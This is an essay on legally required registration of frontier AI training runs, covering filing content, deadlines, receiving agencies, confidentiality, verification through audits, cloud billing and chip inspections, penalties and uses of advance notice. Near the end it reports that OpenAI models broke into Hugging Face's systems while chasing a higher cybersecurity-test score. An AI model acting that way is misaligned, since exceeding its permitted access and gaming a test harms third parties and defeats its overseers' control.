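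Under Belfield's more concrete list, the developer would state whether it expects the model to approach any of its risk thresholds, how it will monitor the model during training, who will test it, and how many weeks and what resources the testers will have. Developers can know the testing arrangements in advance, and these are not very sensitive because companies usually publish them after release. Forecasts of the model's capabilities are less reliable and more sensitive. Some experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues suggested basing such forecasts on small models, which a developer could train before filing.

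The sources disagree most about whether developers should report where the chips are. Belfield wants the location, owner, energy source and total computing power of each cluster. McKernon and colleagues leave out the location because it could help saboteurs and thieves, and because they see little immediate benefit for policymakers. They would ask for the cluster's total FLOP/s and the name of any cloud provider. They also suggest, less strongly, asking for the number and type of chips.

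Belfield replies that secrecy will matter less as clusters grow, because a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for frontier training and people can see its power supply from space. The cluster in the example is much smaller, needing about 65 to 90 megawatts by the earlier estimate for 100,000 chips. Outsiders would find it harder to tell what it is for, so its location is worth protecting. But an authority needs the location to send an inspector, so the developer should file it separately, with an agency used to keeping secrets.

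The same agency could receive the description of the security measures, which the developer needs to have in place before training anyway. Belfield suggests that companies publicly state only that their security is sufficient, and tell the government which of the five RAND security levels they meet. (RAND, a research organisation, devised these levels for the protection of model weights, the file of trained parameters.)

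### When to file

Kolt and colleagues leave open whether developers should report a set number of days in advance or when a model reaches a certain level of capability or risk. The deadline for reporting a planned run has to be a set number of days in advance, because there is no model to test yet.

Suppose the developer wants to start the 42-day run on 12 April 2027. Pre-training would end on 24 May and post-training on 10 June. Mulani and Whittlestone suggested a month's notice for Britain, which would make the filing due by 12 March. The developer would confirm the start within a day or two. By 24 June, two weeks after post-training ends, it would send a completion notice with the actual dates, compute and data. It would also report a cancelled run, so that the register doesn't list runs that never took place.

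The draft US rule in the Federal Register relied instead on quarterly reports, which would have covered the quarter just ended and the next six months. If the developer decided on the run in early April, it would first appear in the report for April to June, which the developer could not complete before the end of June. By 30 June, pre-training would have been over for 37 days and post-training for 20. Even if the developer decided in March, it might not send the report for January to March until mid-April, after the run had started.

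Developers plan most frontier runs more than six months ahead, so a six-month outlook would usually include them. Any it missed would probably use a cluster the developer already operates and data it already has.

McKernon and colleagues object to quarterly reports because they would put constant administrative pressure on companies. Under the US draft, a company that no longer met the criteria would have had to keep reporting until it had filed seven quarterly reports without changes, which takes almost two years. But without regular reports, the authority can't tell whether a company that files nothing has no runs planned or has ignored the law. A short statement twice a year that the company has no unregistered runs would solve this with little extra work.

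A month's notice could also cost the developer about $67 million, at $1.80 per chip-hour, if it settles on its plan late and the 50,000 chips stand idle for 31 days. In practice it would use the chips for something else, but the law could still allow shorter notice if the developer explains why it needs to start sooner.

### What should trigger an amendment

The Partnership on AI advises developers to update their plans "as needed", which is too vague for a law. McKernon and colleagues would require a complete new registry entry when a new version of a model exceeds the most capable earlier version by 20% in size, compute or data. If the same rule applied to plans, the developer in the example would have to amend its filing once the planned total rose above 1.22 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Extending pre-training from 30 to 42 trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.31 × 10²⁶ and require an amendment,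 but repeating 10²⁵ FLOP of training after a failure would not. The comparison should be with the last figure filed, because otherwise a developer could raise its plan by 15% twice without telling anyone.

Adding 100 billion tokens of genetic sequences would increase the training data by only a third of one percent, but it could change what the model can do in biology. A developer should therefore file an amendment when it adds a new type of data, whatever the amount. It should also file one if it starts the run earlier, moves it to another site, or cuts the time for outside testing. The developer decides on all of these changes, so it can report them before they take effect.

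Belfield wants developers to monitor runs because capabilities can differ from the forecast. If a test during training shows that the model has unexpectedly reached a risk threshold, the developer should tell the authority within a day or two. A two-week deadline would use up a third of a six-week run.

Developers can wait to report smaller changes, such as a different learning rate or a slightly different mix of web pages, until the completion notice. They make such changes all the time, and an authority that received a message about each one would have trouble finding the important ones.

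### Which authority should receive it

Kolt and colleagues propose four tests for a government body that receives such information. It should be able to keep the information secret and understand it, have the resources and legal authority to respond, and act impartially. Hardly any existing body passes all four tests.

A technical AI institute would be best able to understand the filings. Kolt and colleagues name the American and British AI safety institutes, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI Security Institute, respectively. Their staff test advanced models, so they could tell whether a filing makes sense. But both institutes began by working with companies voluntarily, and a legislature would have to give them the power to demand filings.

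The US Commerce Department had, or at least believed it had, that power. Its draft relied on the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony. The department had already sent AI companies a compulsory survey in January 2024. Its weakness is that it may not be impartial. In the draft, it justified the reports largely by the needs of the defence industry, and one stated use was to decide whether the government should "stimulate development" of powerful models. An office with that task may be slow to conclude that a run is too dangerous. A security ministry would probably protect the filings better, but it might have the same conflict of interest, and outsiders would find it harder to see how it used the filings.

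Sector regulators are used to enforcing rules against large companies, and some are fairly independent of the government of the day. Kolt and colleagues include the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, among their candidates. But a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any sector while in training, and a regulator of banks or medicines would understand only a small part of the filing.

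An international body could see runs in many countries at once. The closest precedent may be the International Atomic Energy Agency's database of nuclear material, most of which is open only to authorised staff and member states. With an AI register, every member state with access could leak information, and some members would be competitors. McKernon and colleagues prefer national registers because they think a city or state would find it hard to enforce one, and an international register would have to be negotiated among many more parties. They also want governments to run the registers themselves, and cite credit ratings before 2008 and Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft as warnings against outsourcing.

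The best arrangement is probably for a civilian regulator with legal powers to receive the filing, specialists from the technical institute to read it, and a security agency to hold the location and security details. Kolt and colleagues also favour sending different information to different agencies. The danger is that each agency sees only a piece that looks harmless on its own. A biosecurity office might know about the genetic data and a cybersecurity agency about the poorly protected site, without anyone connecting the two. One office therefore has to be responsible for the whole filing, even if it doesn't store every detail.

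### What the public would see

Kolt and colleagues would give details of training runs only to governments. McKernon and colleagues would also keep almost all of their registry confidential, but would let anyone look up whether a model is registered, so that customers can avoid unregistered ones. This works for finished models, which the public will know about anyway, but a public entry for a planned run would reveal to competitors that the developer is about to train a large model. The entry should therefore appear only when the developer releases the model, or after a fixed delay if it never does.

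Belfield sees benefits in telling the public earlier, because schools, job centres and retraining providers could prepare. To do so, they would need to know what the model will be able to do, which is the least certain part of the filing. A start date and a number of operations would probably be of little use to them. One expert in Uuk and colleagues' survey also warned that publication could make competitors race each other. Confidentiality seems the right default, but the authority should publish how many filings it received, how many were late and how often it asked questions. With dozens of filings a year, these totals would reveal little about any one company.

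Confidentiality also needs legal protection. The US draft would have treated all submissions as confidential under the Defense Production Act. Kolt and colleagues suggest "safe harbours", rules that protect companies from liability arising from what they report. Without these rules, a developer's lawyers might advise it to describe its data as vaguely as possible. The law should still punish false filings. Legal protection can't stop hackers, so the authority shouldn't collect details it has no use for. In a breach discovered in 2015, hackers stole 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office.

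### Runs in several countries

The duty to file has to depend on the whole run, wherever the chips are. A company based in one country may train its model in a second, on chips owned by a cloud provider from a third. It may also divide a single run between data centres in different countries. If each country counted only the operations on its own territory, splitting the example run evenly between two countries would leave 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in each, and neither would require a filing at a threshold of 10²⁶.

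According to Steptoe's summary, the US draft applied to "covered U.S. persons", so a US developer would presumably have had to file for a cluster abroad too. This gives the information to the developer's home country, but the host country also has reasons to want it, because it supplies the power and would have to deal with a break-in.

McKernon and colleagues suggest that countries align their forms and recognise each other's registrations. A developer could file the full registration for a training run in its home country and send the host country a shorter notice with the dates, compute, site and an emergency contact. Few developers would want to give a foreign government their architecture and data, which the host rarely needs. But if the home country has no register, the host should be able to demand the full filing, since otherwise no government would receive one.

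### A model filing

The developer in the example might submit the following on 12 March 2027. The company and its plans are invented.

| Field | Entry | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Example AI Ltd, with registration number, responsible director and 24-hour telephone number | Authority; company name public on release |
| Type of run | New general-purpose model, not based on an earlier one | Authority |
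| Dates | Start 12 April 2027; pre-training ends about 24 May, post-training about 10 June | Authority, testers |
| Training compute | 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ of post-training; total 1.02 × 10²⁶, estimated from the design | Authority |
| Model | Transformer with 400 billion active parameters out of 2 trillion; text and images in, text out; no new features that affect monitoring | Authority |
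| Data | 30 trillion tokens of text, computer code and images; no genetic or chemical data; filters against poisoned data | Authority |
| Objectives and techniques | Next-token prediction, then reinforcement learning, mainly on programming, mathematics and office tasks | Authority |
| Hardware | 50,000 chips with a combined peak of 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s; rented from a named cloud provider | Authority |
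| Site and security | Address, power supply, RAND security level and protective measures, in a separate annex | Security agency |
| Expected capability | Likely to approach the company's risk threshold for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons; forecast based on three smaller models | Authority, testers |
| Monitoring | Capability tests after every 10²⁵ FLOP, about every six days; training pauses if the model reaches a risk threshold | Authority, testers |
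| Testing before release | Internal team of 12; two outside organisations with full access for four weeks from 14 June | Authority; public on release |
| Other countries | None; developer and cluster are in the same country | Authority |
| Amendments | Due before total compute exceeds 1.22 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or before any new type of data, earlier start, change of site or cut in testing; within two days of an unexpected test result | Authority |
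| Completion notice | Due by 24 June 2027 | Authority |

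## How an authority could check the filings

A developer could mislead the receiving authority by registering a run with incorrect details, by accident or on purpose, or by training a large model without registering it.

Wrong details in a filing are easier to detect than an unregistered run. The filing gives the authority a company, a site and a set of dates, so it can ask for other records of the same run and compare them. With no filing to start from, the authority would have to know where the country's AI chips are and account for the use of enough of them to rule out a large undeclared run.

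*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides audits of a company's compute in the same way. Auditors have to confirm that the compute they can see is being used as the company claims, and that the company has no other compute. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a rule requiring approval before training runs would need both checks. Registration is less demanding than approval, so fewer developers would have a motive to hide a run. But an authority that only checked the filings it received would still miss any unregistered runs.

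### Developers' own records

The developer holds the most detailed evidence about its own run. The software that assigns jobs to chips records which job ran where and for how long, and the developer saves copies of the model during training. With access to these records, an auditor could check the dates, compute and data in a completion notice. But a dishonest developer could change these records more easily than any others, and they leave out any chips that the logging software doesn't cover.

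*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a detailed plan for keeping and auditing such records. The plan was designed for a slowdown in AI development rather than a registry, so that outsiders could confirm that companies had moved compute away from work that makes models more capable.

Each company would keep a database of all the compute it uses, measured in chip-hours. For research jobs, including training runs, each entry would give the owner, the type of chip, the time window, the code and datasets, and links to any other jobs or AI agents the job started. When a model answers customers or the company's own staff, the entry would give the account that made the request, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It would also include the text, unless the company has promised not to keep it.

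The company would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. Next it would use both AI and human judgment to sort the jobs by whether they contribute to capabilities. Any job that makes models more capable counts, even if it also improves safety. The accounts would list chips that are down, in reserve or not yet in use as idle. In Dean and Larsen's invented example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers, and 7% is idle.

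The company would publish this breakdown regularly, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify it. The report would include an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects the company had classed as not contributing to capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure, but the system doesn't exist yet. When Larsen and Dean (2026) announced the plan on the AI Futures Project's blog, they wrote that they were "not very confident in any given detail".

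Whether a 6% error is acceptable for a registry depends on the size of the company. Suppose the auditor could misjudge 6% of the company's compute. For a company with 500,000 chips like those in the earlier example, that is 30,000 chips, which at 40% utilisation could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 96 days. For a company with 50,000 chips, it is 3,000 chips, which would need more than two and a half years. The audit could therefore more or less rule out an unregistered run of that size at the smaller company, but not at the larger one.

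A registry would also need different entries from the scheme's. The scheme puts a frontier training run in the same category as thousands of small experiments, and its entries for research jobs have no field for the model. An authority has to add up everything that went into one model, so each job's entry would need the number of the registered run it belongs to. The authority would not need customers' conversations or have to decide whether a project advances capabilities, which Dean and Larsen admit is hard to define.

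### What cloud providers know

A developer that rents its chips also leaves records with the cloud provider. The provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer rents and for how long, and where the chips are. It usually doesn't know what the customer is computing, and most customers wouldn't want it to look.

Even so, the authority can check a filing against the provider's bill. The example run uses 50,000 chips for 59 days, or about 71 million chip-hours. At peak speed the chips could perform about 2.55 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, so the 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations in the filing match the planned utilisation of 40%. If the developer had filed 4 × 10²⁵ operations with the same bill, the implied utilisation would have been below 16%, and the authority would have good reason to ask how the developer used the remaining chip time.

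Billing records could also help the authority find unregistered runs. A law could require cloud providers to report every customer that rents enough chips to reach the threshold within six months, which is about 16,000 chips at 10²⁶ FLOP and 40% utilisation. The authority would compare these reports with its register and ask about any customer that wasn't on it. Many would have a legitimate explanation, since a company that serves a popular model to the public may rent as many chips as one that trains models. The reports would miss developers that own their data centres, including some of the largest developers.

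### The US rule on remote access to chips

In November 2026 the United States gave data centres a strong reason to find out who their large customers are. Until then, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had treated cloud computing as outside its export rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took this position in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't import advanced American chips could therefore use them remotely in another country.

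The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips.

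Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it works with. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 such chips, in one data centre or several linked ones. At 40% utilisation, 750 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule applies to much smaller users than a training register would.

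The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including indirect owners. BIS also learns from licence applications which data centres serve large Chinese users. Data centres that were already serving such users before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with US headquarters are exempt only if the supplier reports the transaction, so BIS gets a record of those chips too.

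However, BIS's stated aim is to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits on American technology (BIS, 2026), rather than to learn about training runs. If a French developer rents 50,000 chips in Norway, the new licence duty for remote access doesn't apply, however large the model. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays, so a data centre may need to know roughly what a customer does, but this is much less than knowing the dates, compute and data of a planned run. The lasting benefit for a register may be that data centres will now have staff and procedures for tracing who their customers are, which a government could extend to large customers from any country.

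### Chips, buildings and electricity

To find unregistered runs at companies that own their hardware, an authority could start by tracing chip sales from the factory onward, since only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Manufacturers know the first buyer, and resellers know later ones. The US government already requires chip factories and chip-packaging companies to look into the firms whose designs they produce. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out additional checks, and the November 2026 rule tightened them.

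An authority can learn from sales records how many chips a company has bought, but not where they are a year later. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia will require location checks from specialised AI cloud firms outside the United States, though it has given no start date. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, says the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

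Large data centres are easier to find than individual chips. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) compiled detailed information on 403 of them, with an average power capacity of 40 megawatts. The example cluster, at 65 to 90 megawatts, is above that average. But these sites also run online shops, social networks and ordinary cloud services, and Guidi and colleagues had to estimate each site's electricity use.

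Grid operators and utilities have the actual figures, and the US government may soon collect them. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the US Energy Information Administration proposed on 27 November an annual survey of data centres of one megawatt or more, covering about 1,400 filers. The example cluster would be far above that minimum. However, the results of an annual survey could easily reach the authority months after a 59-day run had ended. A site that serves a model to customers can also use as much power as one that trains a model.

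Electricity data is therefore most useful for listing sites large enough for a registrable run. The authority could then ask each owner what the site is for. The US draft rule of 2024 would also have required companies to report large computing clusters directly.

### Inspections and Shavit's 2023 proposal

An inspector can count the chips at a site, compare their serial numbers with sales records and ask to see the logs before anyone has had time to alter them. But a chip that is training an unregistered model looks the same as any other chip. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit proposed to solve this by having the chips keep their own records.

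Each chip in a large cluster holds a part of the model's parameters in its memory. Under the proposal, the chip's built-in software would pause it at random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, and copy that part. The developer would keep the copy, and the chip would store only a hash, a short code computed from the copy. The hash doesn't reveal the parameters, but it wouldn't match the copy if someone later changed it. The developer would also have to keep a "training transcript" with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

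Inspectors would later pick chips at random, check them for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to provide the transcript of the training that produced it. The inspectors and the developer would then test whether that transcript leads to the recorded parameters, using a method that keeps the developer's data and model secret. They could establish how much compute the training used and check the types of data, so the method would help detect false filings as well as missing ones.

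The authority wouldn't have to inspect many chips, because one with the wrong record is enough. For a run that lasts as long as the period between inspections, the number is:

chips to inspect = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

Here p is the chance of detection the authority wants, and q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a record of the run. Suppose a company owns 500,000 chips and uses a tenth of them for an unregistered run lasting a month. By the end of the month, about 95% of the chips in the run will have saved at least one record, so q is 0.095. For a 90% chance of detection, the authority has to inspect 24 chips. A slower run on fewer chips would be almost as easy to detect, because inspectors would have more months to find it.

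The guarantee is weaker near the threshold. A record from early in a run doesn't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped before the run became large enough to register. Shavit therefore calculates the chance of detection for runs of at least twice the threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would probably miss the example run, which only just exceeds it. To catch such runs, they could look for runs half that size and ask the developer to explain them.

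Shavit also estimated the staff needed to detect runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. If the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to carry out roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. At 1,000 inspections each, that would take 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency's 280 in 2021. Detecting runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would take only about 23 inspectors. The number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the world's total computing power, so these estimates would need frequent updating.

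The proposal depends on solving several problems that Shavit left open. Repeating a whole run to check its transcript would cost as much as the original and might not give exactly the same result, so inspectors need a cheaper test that is hard to fool. Some chips would have to be exempt because the chip's software can't reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. By 2023 companies had also bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features.

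Work from 2026 makes parts of this look more practical. Nvidia's location checks would help an authority track roughly where chips are. Dean and Larsen propose collecting much of the same information about workloads through ordinary company software. This doesn't require new chips, but it makes the authority more dependent on the company and its auditor. Neither project tests whether random copies and transcripts would work on a real frontier run. An authority that opened a register in 2027 would therefore do better to plan on audits and site visits, and add records from the chips later if they prove reliable.

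### Whistleblowers

Employees may know things that an authority can't find in any log, such as why a manager left a type of data out of a filing. A large run involves engineers, data specialists and people who arrange chips and power, and any of them could report it. Insiders are also the people most likely to notice two of the risks that Dean and Larsen say remain in their scheme: deception by executives, and conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about.

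Whistleblowers need a secure way to contact the authority, protection from dismissal, and a law that overrides their confidentiality agreements. Requiring developers to show the registration number to everyone working on a run would also help, because staff would notice if there wasn't one. Even so, an authority can't count on someone coming forward. Employees may own shares in the company, or not know enough about the run to realise it is above the threshold. Some reports will be mistaken, so the authority should treat a tip as a reason to inspect rather than as proof.

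### Penalties

Filing costs little, so penalties matter mainly for the few developers that would rather keep a run secret. At $1.80 per chip-hour, the example run costs about $127 million. A fine of $1 million would add less than 1% to that, and some companies would pay it rather than file. If the authority finds only one hidden run in four, hiding a run loses money on average only if the fine is more than four times what the developer gains from secrecy.

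Honest mistakes call for a much milder response, because a developer that risks a huge fine for correcting its own figures will be tempted to leave them wrong. The law could let developers correct errors without penalty, charge a modest daily fine for late filings and keep the heaviest fines for deliberate concealment. Refusing an inspection should count as concealment, since otherwise a developer with something to hide would always refuse. Shavit makes the same point by comparing inspections to financial audits, where refusal is a sign of guilt.

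Personal responsibility may do as much as the size of the fine to keep filings accurate. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their compute figures in documents where false statements have legal consequences. They would start with the safety frameworks required by SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or direct regulation. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures much more carefully themselves. The equivalent for a register would be having the responsible director sign each filing.

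### Developers abroad

Fines don't work on a developer that has no staff, property or customers in the authority's country. The authority can ask the host government to inspect the site, but that government may refuse, or may be paying for the run.

The United States has more leverage than most countries because so many advanced chips depend on its technology. In the November 2026 rule, BIS threatens foreign companies involved in evasion with temporary export bans or a place on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips. A future US government could use the same threats to make foreign developers register their training runs. Foreign companies might contest these threats, though. Morrison Foerster already considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier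 data centre projects open to dispute.

Most other governments can't cut off the supply of chips. They could ban unregistered developers from selling models in their country, which would hurt a company that wants customers there but not one that trains a model for its own use. An American threat to cut off chips would have little effect on a developer that can get enough of them made without American technology.

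Governments that don't trust each other would need to inspect each other's chips. Shavit cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons, under which Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. A country that didn't want foreign inspectors in its data centres could send the servers chosen for inspection to a neutral site, after removing sensitive parts such as storage. If several companies or countries might be sharing one run, inspectors would have to treat all their chips as a single stock. That would take many more inspections, and Shavit thinks this would probably be feasible only for the very largest runs.

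## What a government could do with advance notice

The example developer files on 12 March for a run that starts on 12 April. This gives the authority a month before training begins and about three months before outside testers get the finished model. What it can do in that time depends on its legal powers, which could range from storing the filing to forbidding the run.

### Responses that let the run go ahead

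**Keeping a record** helps mainly after something has gone wrong. Suppose thieves put the parameters of an unknown model online. The authority could compare the file with the sizes and designs on its register, work out which company probably trained the model, and call the emergency number. McKernon and colleagues compare this with company registration, which requires a company to name someone to accept legal papers on its behalf so that a court case can begin. A record requires only a secure database and a few staff, but it would not prevent the theft.

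**Asking questions** can prevent some accidents. In the example filing, the company forecasts that the model will approach the company's risk threshold for cyberattacks. An official could ask whether the computers used for training have an internet connection, who can copy the parameters, and what test result would make the company stop. A company without a good answer would have a month to find one. This works only if the law requires the company to answer by a deadline and the authority has staff who can recognise an evasive reply.

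In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law, based partly on risk assessments, that would make some of these answers compulsory. Companies would have to complete an assessment each time they start training a new frontier model or start using it internally, according to a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). An authority with a register would know when to expect each assessment and would notice if one was missing.

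**Preparing tests** is probably the best use of notice that doesn't restrict the developer. The US government already tests some models before release. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to plan for a government access period of up to 30 days. Thirty days is enough to run existing tests, but hardly enough to build a realistic copy of a hospital network and see whether the model can break into it. In the example, the authority would have 94 days between the filing and the start of outside testing. It would still need access to the model, which a filing doesn't provide.

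**Requiring security measures** is the first response that changes how the developer carries out the run. The developer saves copies of the model throughout training, so thieves could steal a partly trained model within days of the start. A government could imitate a US programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, which McKernon and colleagues describe. Under that programme, laboratories report who has access to the material and how they protect it, and the government inspects them and checks the backgrounds of key people. For AI, the authority would need a published standard, such as a RAND security level, and inspectors who can tell whether a company meets it. It would also have to act early, because if it found a serious weakness a week before the start, the developer could probably fix it only by postponing the run.

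### Waiting, refusing and the start of licensing

A waiting period could apply before or after training. A wait before training would give the authority time to ask questions and inspect the site while the company can still change its plans cheaply.

Amodei proposes that for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company should not be allowed to use it to improve future models. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building ever more capable successors without human involvement. In the example, post-training ends on 10 June, so a 60-day wait would last until 9 August and a 90-day wait until 8 September. The authority would know these dates from the filing and the completion notice, but it would need access to the company's internal logs to check that nobody used the model for research during the wait.

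Lifland estimates that if this started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in an AI model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland acknowledges that the assumption about coverage is generous.

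**Refusing permission** could reduce the risk most directly, if the authority is right about the danger and the developer can't train the model in another country. To justify a refusal and defend it in court, the authority would need published criteria, evidence about the particular run, and an appeals procedure.

Registration becomes licensing when a training run can't start without the authority's approval. US drug regulation has both kinds of rule. A company may begin a clinical trial 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency puts the trial on hold, but it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. A waiting period during which the authority can object is like the rule for trials, because the authority has to act and give reasons to stop a run. If the authority can extend the wait without limit, or has to certify a company's security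 before training begins, the company needs permission, even if the law calls the process registration.

By this definition, Amodei's proposal is not quite licensing, because the government could block the training, internal use or release of a frontier model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, but companies wouldn't have to wait for approval each time. The EU's chemicals law combines the two approaches. As McKernon and colleagues explain, companies must register every substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, but need special authorisation only for substances of high concern. An AI law could similarly require most developers above the threshold to file a notice, and require permission only for runs with specific warning signs, such as a previous model that had helped testers design a pathogen.

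### A model that never leaves the company

Advance notice matters most for a model that its developer uses internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that such models can be riskier than released ones because companies often remove the safeguards that make them refuse harmful requests, and may let them read private code, change experimental software or launch training runs. Customers, journalists and outside researchers never see these models, so regulators learn only what the company tells them. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to begin oversight but could get it only through oversight.

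A law could try to solve this by requiring notice before internal use as well as before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that in most of the cases it examined, the word "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. But internal use often has no clear starting date, because engineers may try an unfinished model on real work, keep training it and gradually give it more access. The start of a large training run is much easier to identify.

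In an incident of this kind in 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI (2026) says that one of them was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. A duty to notify before release would never have applied to that model. OpenAI's timeline includes a training run for an experimental, unreleased model that began on 7 May, and the programmer Simon Willison suspects that the break-in happened during training (Willison, 2026). If so, even notice before internal use would have come too late.

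If the run was large enough to require registration, an authority with a month's notice would have heard about it by 7 April. It could then have asked how OpenAI separated the training environment from the internet. It might not have thought to ask, and OpenAI might sincerely have answered that the separation was secure. Even so, someone outside the company would have had a chance to check before the model could do any damage.

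A form completed before training can't cover everything that later happens to an internal model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report on such a model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. The authority could use its register to decide which companies to ask for these reports and when. Amodei also wants evaluators to work inside companies, with roughly the same access as employees, and says that Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could see how a model's uses change from week to week.

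### A small model for political manipulation

Registering large runs would do almost nothing about a campaign that uses a small model to deceive voters. Suppose a company releases a model with 8 billion active parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training it takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a fourteenth of the lower of the two common thresholds. A political consultant downloads the model and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of posts from local Facebook groups, so that its messages sound as if local people wrote them. The fine-tuning takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or less than three and a half hours on one chip like those in the earlier example.

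A government would have to set the threshold about two million times lower than 10²⁵ FLOP to cover the consultant's run. Students and hobbyists would have to register their small projects, and the authority still wouldn't know which ones concerned an election. The harm depends on fake accounts, voter lists and advertising money, so election officials and social media companies are better placed to detect it.

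McKernon and colleagues include manipulation and disinformation among the risks that motivate their register. Registration could help a little if a manipulation or disinformation campaign used a very large model, because the authority could ask the model's developer to test how persuasive it is. These risks are a weak reason to register training runs, though, because a small model can already write convincing messages in large numbers.

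### What a filing could have revealed about Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic did this mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic may wait longer if necessary.

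Some people doubted that this was a real delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished pre-training some models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway.

An authority with a register might have been able to answer. If the month's notice from the example had been compulsory and Anthropic had planned to start on 16 November, it would have filed the start date, the compute and the cluster by 16 October. When no confirmation of the start arrived by 18 November, the authority would have asked why, almost two weeks before the public heard anything. Completion notices for earlier runs would also have shown whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training another model.

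But this depends on when Anthropic changed its plans, and Amodei wrote only that it had done so "recently". If Anthropic decided before the filing was due, it would never have had to register a November run. The authority would have received its first filing in December, for the January run, and would have had no record of an earlier date. A six-month outlook like the one in the US draft rule would have been more useful, because it could have included the November run much earlier.

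With both filings, the authority could have compared the two plans. A large increase in compute would suggest that Anthropic was also using the extra weeks to prepare a bigger run. A higher RAND level in the security annex would be good evidence of progress. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 security issues, but that number is less informative than the RAND level because most of the issues could be minor. The authority would learn very little about alignment from either filing, because the company can test alignment only on a model it has trained.

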